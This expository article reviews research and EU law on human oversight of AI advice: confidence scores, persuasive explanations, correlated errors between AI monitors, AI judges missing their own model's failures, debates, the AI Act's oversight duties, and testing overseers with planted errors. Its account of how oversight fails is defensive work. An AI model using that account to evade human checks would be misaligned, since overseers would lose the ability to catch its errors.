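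The AI was right on 87.7 percent of 1,918 sentences, and a majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 percent or lower, the raters were right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI 60.5 percent. Giving those sentences to the raters and the rest to the AI raised accuracy to 89.3 percent.

Showing the confidence to the raters worked less well. On the same 280 sentences, raters who saw the AI's verdict and its confidence did worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong, even though the confidence shown was always low. Those who saw only the verdict did not do significantly worse. The difference between the two aided groups may be due to chance, but showing low confidence did not prevent wrong verdicts from misleading raters.

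Handing over cases helped much less in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. The AI was wrong and the people were right on 8.9 percent of questions, so dividing the questions perfectly between them would have raised accuracy from 68.9 to about 78 percent. Assigning questions by confidence raised it to only 69.3 percent, because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

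Comparing confidence scores from several machines is even harder, because 90 percent from one may mean something different from 90 percent from another. The trivia teams that Gor and colleagues studied saw confidence scores from two AI systems, but cited them as the reason for only 2.2 percent of their decisions about whether to revise an answer. Those decisions were right 52.3 percent of the time, compared with 92.4 percent for decisions based on the players' own knowledge.

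A machine's confidence can also affect how sure people feel. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their own decisions 0.2 to 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when the AI was more certain. Explaining the AI's verdict or its uncertainty did not change their average confidence. The increase was small, but an operator who feels surer because the computer is certain has less reason to check the gauge.

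### Why explanations persuade

Explanations often have the same effect as the separate verdicts on used cars. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured over-reliance and under-reliance directly. Explanations and other aids improved people's reliance in seven, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the studies tested novices, so the review provides little evidence about experienced supervisors. Romeo and Conti concluded from their review that explanations can make a system more acceptable to users but often don't make their decisions more accurate. Very technical and very simple explanations could both strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI.

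In a small experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people gave an answer, then could revise it after seeing the AI's prediction and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation did not raise accuracy above the level reached with the prediction alone, but people's average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81.

Most explanations describe how the machine reached its answer and add no evidence about the case. At reactor 3, the computer might explain its advice by reporting that the core is at 230 °C and the limit is 210 °C. That would be an accurate account of its reasoning even if a broken sensor produced the 230 °C reading. The operator would understand the advice better but still not know whether to believe it.

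Explanations can also draw attention away from the evidence. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which showing people how a model worked could make them less likely to notice its large errors. They also cite a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues in which explanations with no useful content could increase trust. In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong.

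### Reasons that are cheap to check

Fok and Weld argued in 2024 that explanations rarely help people and machines do better together, and that an explanation helps only when it lets a person verify the machine's answer. If they are right, many experiments tested the wrong kind of explanation.

The argument partly concerns the cost of checking. Suppose the advice is wrong 5 percent of the time, a check catches 80 percent of the errors, and each error caught saves an hour of work. The average benefit of a check is

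0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes.

An operator who skips a ten-minute check is behaving reasonably, because the check isn't worth the time. An explanation that cuts the check to one minute makes it worthwhile. For example, if the explanation is "The coolant pipe is blocked, because flow meter 3 shows almost no flow", the operator can quickly check it by looking at that meter or at another instrument downstream. A list of how heavily the computer weighted each variable doesn't shorten the check in this way.

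The strongest evidence for this view comes from the 280 hard sentences in the experiment by Jain and colleagues. They compared nine versions of the AI's help, each with a separate group of raters. One group saw the AI's search results and exact quotations from web pages, but no reasoning or verdict. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, these raters were right 79.3 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for unaided raters. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0 percent of the time, compared with 61.5 percent for unaided raters, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict were right 86 percent of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

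The quotations helped raters tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice, while the full explanation mostly made them more likely to accept the advice. With majority votes from raters who had the quotations, the combined accuracy of people and AI on all 1,918 sentences rose from 89.3 to 91.3 percent.

The benefit did not last. In a later round, after practice, the raters judged 82.7 percent of all the sentences correctly without help, up from 75.1 percent. The quotations no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences, and adding the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy. A display that helps a new operator may therefore need retesting once that operator has experience.

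People can also be swayed by explanations that only appear to offer evidence. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the AI explanations in their trivia tournament. An explanation that showed an understanding of the question was among the best signs of a right answer, but players responded more to quotation marks and to wording that resembled the question. Only the use of specific evidence from the question was among the best predictors of both correctness and the players' choices. Players also abandoned wrong answers 12 percent more often when explanations cited specific clues, although the researchers did not vary the explanations at random.

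Another approach is to present evidence for and against several answers and let the person choose. Miller proposed this in 2023 as "evaluative AI". *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested evaluative assistance with people reporting illegal online content, who had to choose the legal provision the content broke. When the AI was wrong, people given this assistance had about 11 times the odds of choosing the right provision as people given conventional explanations. For example, if 20 percent of people given conventional explanations had been right, that would correspond to about 73 percent of people given evaluative assistance. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from about 4 to 28 times.

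The kind of error mattered about as much as the kind of help. People's odds of choosing correctly were about ten times as high when the AI suggested a provision that was entirely out of scope as when it suggested one that was nearly right.

A person may also judge advice better when asked about it directly. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts rated teaching videos, saw an AI system's ratings, and recorded how far they agreed with each one. They disagreed with 44 percent of the errors the researchers had planted and with 10 percent of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. But they changed their own ratings only slightly more often after seeing a planted error (21 percent) than after seeing a correct rating (17 percent), so they may have lost some of the benefit of the good advice.

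### A second machine

A second machine can catch mistakes that the first one made at random, and it can do so faster than a person. What it adds depends on how often the two fail together. Suppose that each of two AI models wrongly accepts 20 percent of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, where 0 means independent and 1 means that they always fail together, both accept

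0.04 + 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 8 percent.

The second model then catches 60 percent of the first one's errors instead of 80 percent. The errors it misses are also the most misleading, because the supervisor sees two machines agree.

Correlations of this size occur in practice. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared pairs from 15 open-weight language models and found an average correlation of 0.25 between their errors. The two models in a pair falsely agreed on 13.3 percent of false claims. Reading the models' internal activity instead of their answers cut this to 9.1 percent, but only because that method was more accurate, and its errors were at least as correlated.

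*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more shared errors among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or architecture. A supervisor who wants a second opinion should therefore probably look for an accurate model from a different developer.

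An AI model may miss more failures when it judges its own work. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), five AI models judged whether AI agents had done office tasks properly. Relative to the other judges on the same work, three of the five caught 24 to 33 percentage points fewer of their own model's failures than of other models' failures. The judges caught 82 percent of blatant failures, where the work had failed at least four of the researchers' checks, but 32 percent of failures where it had failed only one.

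Those judges did not have the list of checks. When the researchers gave the list to their own AI judge, that judge agreed with a human reviewer more often than two human reviewers agreed with each other. A second machine may therefore be more useful for testing specific requirements than for giving a general opinion.

If the temperature sensor at reactor 3 is broken, even a different developer's model would receive the same faulty readings. An older, simpler program that uses coolant flow and pressure instead could catch the error, even if it were less accurate overall.

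### Critiques and debates

A second machine can also point out possible flaws and leave the judgement to the person. In *PRISM* (2026), an AI system that reviewed scientific papers found 64 percent of the known critical flaws, while human reviews found 31 percent. About 3.6 percent of the flaws the system reported were invented, compared with about 16 percent for another system. Both rates of invented flaws are minimums, because the test tended not to count doubtful flaws as invented.

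A study of law students by Worledge and colleagues shows that people can use this kind of help to find errors. Compared with students working alone, those with the AI assistant made 62 percent fewer errors about the balance owed, 48 percent fewer about the debtor's address and 47 percent fewer about the date of the last payment. A reader can compare these facts with a quoted passage in seconds, which fits the argument about checks that take little effort. However, the study did not test the assistant without its quotations, so it can't show how much they contributed.

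An AI system that finds more errors than a person does not necessarily improve the decisions they make together. According to Jain and colleagues, an earlier system called CriticGPT (2024) outperformed individual people, but people working with it did not outperform the system alone. A critique can also lead different people towards the same opinion. In a trial reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who had read the same AI critique of a paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are far too few to show an effect, but when supervisors have all read the same critique, their judgments may be less independent than they appear.

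In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, so the person sees an objection to each. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people judged factual claims correctly 70.1 percent of the time after a debate, more often than after advice from a single AI. But in the experiment by Jain and colleagues, showing raters opposing arguments removed both the over-reliance caused by one full explanation and the benefit when the AI was right. The raters did about as well as if they had ignored the debate.

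*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests a possible reason. Human judges in that study gained substantially from debates, which the paper attributes to the information the debates supplied. Jain and colleagues' raters could already search the web, so the debate may have given them little new information. People who discussed the debate in a group that included AI judges were not significantly more accurate than people who discussed it only among themselves.

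## Legal duties of human oversight and tests of whether it works

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of AI systems that the EU classes as high-risk. The requirement does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and the EU has not yet settled how an inspector would tell whether a supervisor's check works.

### What the AI Act requires

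The high-risk uses listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include safety components in critical infrastructure, software that sorts job applications, and credit scoring. The Act divides the duties between the provider, who develops the AI system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must be in proportion to those risks. The people who oversee the system must be able to:

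- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system in a safe state.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use and alert the provider and the authorities if the system may present a risk. If the Act applied at reactor 3, the software company would have to supply the override and explain the computer's limits, and the plant would have to train the operator.

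Deployers must ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, as far as they control it. The wording does not mention calibration, and a temperature reading that is 5 degrees too high is still relevant. The duty fits a set of job applications better than readings from a faulty thermometer, though a regulator might read it more broadly.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, unless the law considers this disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum. The second person adds little protection if both judge the same blurred photograph.

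### When the duties apply

As of December 2026, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies. Both were due to start applying to most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in late July, postponed them.

| High-risk systems | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| **Uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure** | 2 December 2027 |
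| **AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices** | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The EU postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management, so a provider who wants to follow an official EU standard for human oversight has to wait.

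Some systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. AI in machinery will come under separate rules, which the Commission must write so that they apply by 2 August 2028.

A weaker duty, already in force since February 2025, requires providers and deployers to attend to their staff's AI literacy, meaning their ability to understand and use AI. The July amendment reduced the requirement from ensuring literacy to supporting its development, and employers need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

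### Awareness and working conditions

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, write that the Act's clause on automation bias is, to their knowledge, the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act names no other, and they found little in the legislative record to explain the choice. People who oversee AI are probably subject to other biases too, including algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept a machine's advice. Article 14 has no matching clause on under-reliance, although a supervisor who heeds the warning about automation bias may reject more correct advice as well as more wrong advice.

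Their main objection is that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the two involved. The provider must make awareness of the bias possible, but the bias occurs at the deployer's workplace. A software company can put a warning on the screen at reactor 3, but it doesn't decide how many other alarms the operator must handle. The clause requires only awareness, though the company also controls the screen's design, which can itself encourage over-reliance. The life-support simulation gives some support to this objection, since many students followed the wrong diagnosis despite a warning.

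Other parts of the Act deal with design and working conditions. Article 14 requires suitable interfaces, and Article 26 requires training, authority and support, so a regulator could use them to demand a better display or a second operator. But neither article sets a minimum time for a decision or links these measures to automation bias.

The clause will also be hard to enforce. To prove that automation bias caused a bad decision, an inspector would need to know the right decision and have reason to think the person would have reached it without the machine. In many cases, such as hiring, nobody knows the right decision. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the coming standards refer to current research on automation bias and hold providers and deployers responsible together.

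### Twelve false assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025*, published in September 2025, lists twelve assumptions about human oversight that the EDPS considers wrong or misleading.

| Subject | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| **The machine** | It will work only in the conditions its designers expected. It will hand unusual cases to a person. |
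| **The person and the machine together** | Automation does not influence human judgement. A decision is not automated if a person supervises it. The person has the authority to decide. People and machines do better together. The person has the means to override the machine. Explanations improve oversight. Oversight can make up for the machine's defects. |
| **The person** | The person knows what to do, is able to do it, and intends to reduce the risks. |

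Several of these assumptions are sometimes true. For example, the trivia teams did better with AI than either the people or the AI did alone. But it is a mistake to take these assumptions for granted when designing a system or writing a rule.

Human supervisors may be unable to overrule an algorithm in practice even when the rules allow it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different amounts of help. Advisers were allowed to change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

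Incentives can similarly make human review ineffective. Robodebt, an Australian system used from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare claimants' declared incomes with tax records and produced debt notices. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but many processed them without a proper review. Their targets rewarded the number of notices they issued, so telling them about automation bias would probably have changed little.

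The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. The person needs a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override the machine, and intentions that fit the role. The Patriot crew in 2003 could withhold fire and had good reason to avoid killing an allied crew, but they lacked the relevant information, so a rule that secured only the other three conditions would not have helped them.

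### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. The 41 policies he examined rely on people to oversee algorithms, which the evidence suggests people do badly. An agency can then defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the employee who is supposed to catch its mistakes, and blame that employee for any that get through. Green would instead require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using it at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

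The EDPS describes how IBM's Watson for Oncology, which fits this criticism, recommended some cancer treatments that were unsafe or unsuitable. Its providers relied on oncologists to catch the errors, but many oncologists lacked the time to challenge the system or did not understand it well enough to do so.

The experimental results are more mixed than Green's first claim suggests, because some people catch a useful share of wrong advice. His second claim still holds if an agency adopts the algorithm without finding out how well people catch its mistakes.

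Accountability is one reason to keep a human supervisor even if they are no more accurate on average than the machine, since someone has to answer for a decision that takes away a person's liberty or income. Holding someone accountable is fair only if they could have decided otherwise. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

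Contestability, the chance to challenge a decision, is probably a stronger reason for human oversight. Someone who has lost a benefit may bring a payslip that the computer never received, which gives the official hearing the appeal independent evidence. A human check is most likely to help when the person has such evidence. They can also have it in unusual cases, as with the operator who can see that the tank is empty. A person with the power to stop the system can also end a run of errors after noticing only one.

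None of this requires a person to approve every recommendation. A plant could leave routine adjustments to the computer and have people handle appeals, unusual cases and emergencies. But research on degrees of automation has found that people who seldom make the decisions tend to do worse when they suddenly have to.

### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues, a group of 20 researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields, describe oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective, in their view, if it makes harm less likely or less severe. By this standard, a signature on every recommendation does not show that oversight works.

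Human oversight can reduce harm in three increasingly demanding ways. The person can take over when the machine fails, detect its errors while it runs, or work with it to do better than either would alone.

The framework separates three layers of oversight, which differ in what they could discover about a slowly drifting sensor.

| Layer | Example | What it can discover about the drift |
|---|---|---|
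| **Real-time** | An operator judges each recommendation | Usually nothing until the error is large, because each reading looks plausible |
| **Systemic** | Engineers study many decisions over weeks | A growing gap between the sensor and an independent measurement |
| **Compliance** | An officer enforces legal and contractual duties | A missed calibration, but not the drift itself |

Suppose the storage tank's sensor has drifted by 2 degrees, and a second, accurate sensor measures the same temperature. Each sensor has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, so the difference between their readings has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²) = 2.8 degrees. An operator who compares them once has no reason to suspect drift from a 2-degree gap, because noise often produces a gap that large. An engineer who averages 100 comparisons reduces the noise to 0.28 degrees, which makes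 the 2-degree drift about seven times the noise.

The second sensor is essential here because Klymenko proved that no one can tell drift from a real change using the first sensor's readings alone. Systemic oversight can detect drift only if the plant provides independent data to compare with those readings.

The layers are roles, and one person can have several. If an operator gets three shutdown warnings in a month and finds the tank normal each time, the operator can't diagnose drift from that alone but can report the pattern to the engineers. Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the template revealed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The researchers did not measure whether the template reduced harm.

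### Checklists and planted errors

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways to inspect oversight. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that there is a stop button and that someone has told the overseers about automation bias. This takes little effort, but a plant can pass every item even if its operators accept every recommendation. The auditor can instead watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect and correct errors, which takes time and expertise.

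Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with tests of people, for instance by running a test when the checklist gives an unclear result. That could miss the most worrying case, in which human oversight clearly satisfies the checklist but still fails. The risk of harm seems a better reason to run a test than an unclear checklist result.

A practical test is to insert known errors, also called seeded errors, among ordinary cases. Airport software similarly inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags. For an industrial plant, testers could replay past cases with known outcomes in a simulator and introduce errors into some of them.

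In the first test, the testers change only the recommendation and leave the sensor readings alone, so a supervisor who looks at the gauge can see the conflict. In the second, they corrupt a sensor reading before it reaches the computer, so the state estimate, the diagnosis, the recommendation and every display connected to that sensor change together. If no supervisor catches the corrupted readings, the plant probably needs an independent instrument more than better supervisors.

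The test must also include plenty of correct advice, because a supervisor who rejects everything would catch every planted error. Testers should record the final decision as well as the rejection, since rejecting wrong advice helps only if the supervisor then does something better.

Suppose a test gives these results.

| Type of case | Cases | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong recommendation, sound readings** | 100 | 80 |
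| **Wrong recommendation from a corrupted reading** | 100 | 20 |
| **Right recommendation** | 1,000 | 30 |

Suppose also that in real use the computer is right 95 percent of the time, half of its errors come from bad readings, and the supervisor makes the right decision after 40 percent of all rejections. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 50 are wrong, 25 with sound readings and 25 with bad ones. The supervisor rejects 20 of the first group and 5 of the second, and corrects 40 percent of these 25 rejected errors, or 10. The supervisor also rejects 3 percent of the 950 right recommendations, an average of 28.5, and makes the wrong decision after 60 percent of those rejections, which adds about 17 mistakes.

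The check therefore lowers accuracy slightly. It would still be worthwhile if following wrong advice did ten times as much damage as wrongly departing from right advice, because the 10 corrections would then count as much as 100 new mistakes. If the testers had planted only the first kind of error, they would have expected 16 corrections, overstating the benefit by more than half. Even 10 is optimistic if a supervisor who rejects advice based on a bad reading has only that reading to work from.

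### How many cases a test needs

The number of cases depends on how precise the result has to be. To estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *E*, with 95 percent confidence, a test needs about

n = p(1 − p) × (1.96 / E)²

cases. The safe choice before the test is p = 0.5, which gives the largest answer. For a margin of 10 percentage points, n is 0.25 × 19.6² = 96. For a margin of 5 points, it is 384. The test needs that many errors of each kind, which is why the example has 100 of both.

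Short tests can look more convincing than they are. A supervisor who catches all 10 planted errors could still miss as many as 26 percent of errors in the long run, since someone with that miss rate would get a perfect score about one time in 20. To show by the same standard that the miss rate is below 10 percent, the supervisor would have to catch 29 in a row.

The test needs a larger sample of right recommendations because small differences in how often the supervisor rejects them matter. In the example, the check neither raises nor lowers accuracy if the supervisor rejects about 1.8 percent of right recommendations. If the supervisor had rejected 3 of 100 in the test, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 8 percent, so the testers couldn't tell whether the check helped. With 30 rejections in 1,000, the range is about 2 to 4 percent.

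Few supervisors could sit through 1,200 cases. A plant could divide the cases among 50 people, with four planted errors each, and learn how well the group does on average. Four errors would reveal very little about any one person, though, and the average could be good even if a few people miss almost everything. The margin of error would also be wider than the formula gives, because answers from the same person tend to be similar.

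### What planted errors can't measure

In the example, one case in six is wrong, compared with one in 20 in real use. Supervisors who see errors that often will probably look harder for them, so the test will overstate how well the check works. To include the same 200 errors at the real rate of 5 percent, the test would need 4,000 cases. If the computer were right 99 percent of the time, the test would need 20,000.

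Testers can also plant only the errors they think of, and they may miss the same ones that the system's designers missed. Invented errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. Errors taken from past incidents would be more realistic, but they would not include any that nobody noticed. Testers can't say which outputs are errors when there is no agreed right answer, as with some questions of fairness.

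Testing during live operation would be more realistic but also dangerous. An operator might act on a false reading before the testers could intervene. Testers can prevent this by blocking the action, but operators who know that tests occur might still dismiss a real alarm as another test.

Separate cases also can't test systemic oversight. For that, testers could add a slow drift to a copy of the plant's records and count the days before the engineers notice and the wrong recommendations the computer makes in the meantime. Each trial gives only one result, so a plant would need many trials, with different sensors and drift speeds, to estimate how often its engineers would find a drift in time.

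Test results also go out of date. Langer and colleagues note that a new version of the AI system or a change of staff may call for another test, and that findings from one workplace may not carry over to the next. A plant that updates its software every month can't replay thousands of cases each time. It could insert a few errors into regular training sessions and add up the results over a year, but the total would combine several versions of the software, so a version that made the human check much worse might go unnoticed.
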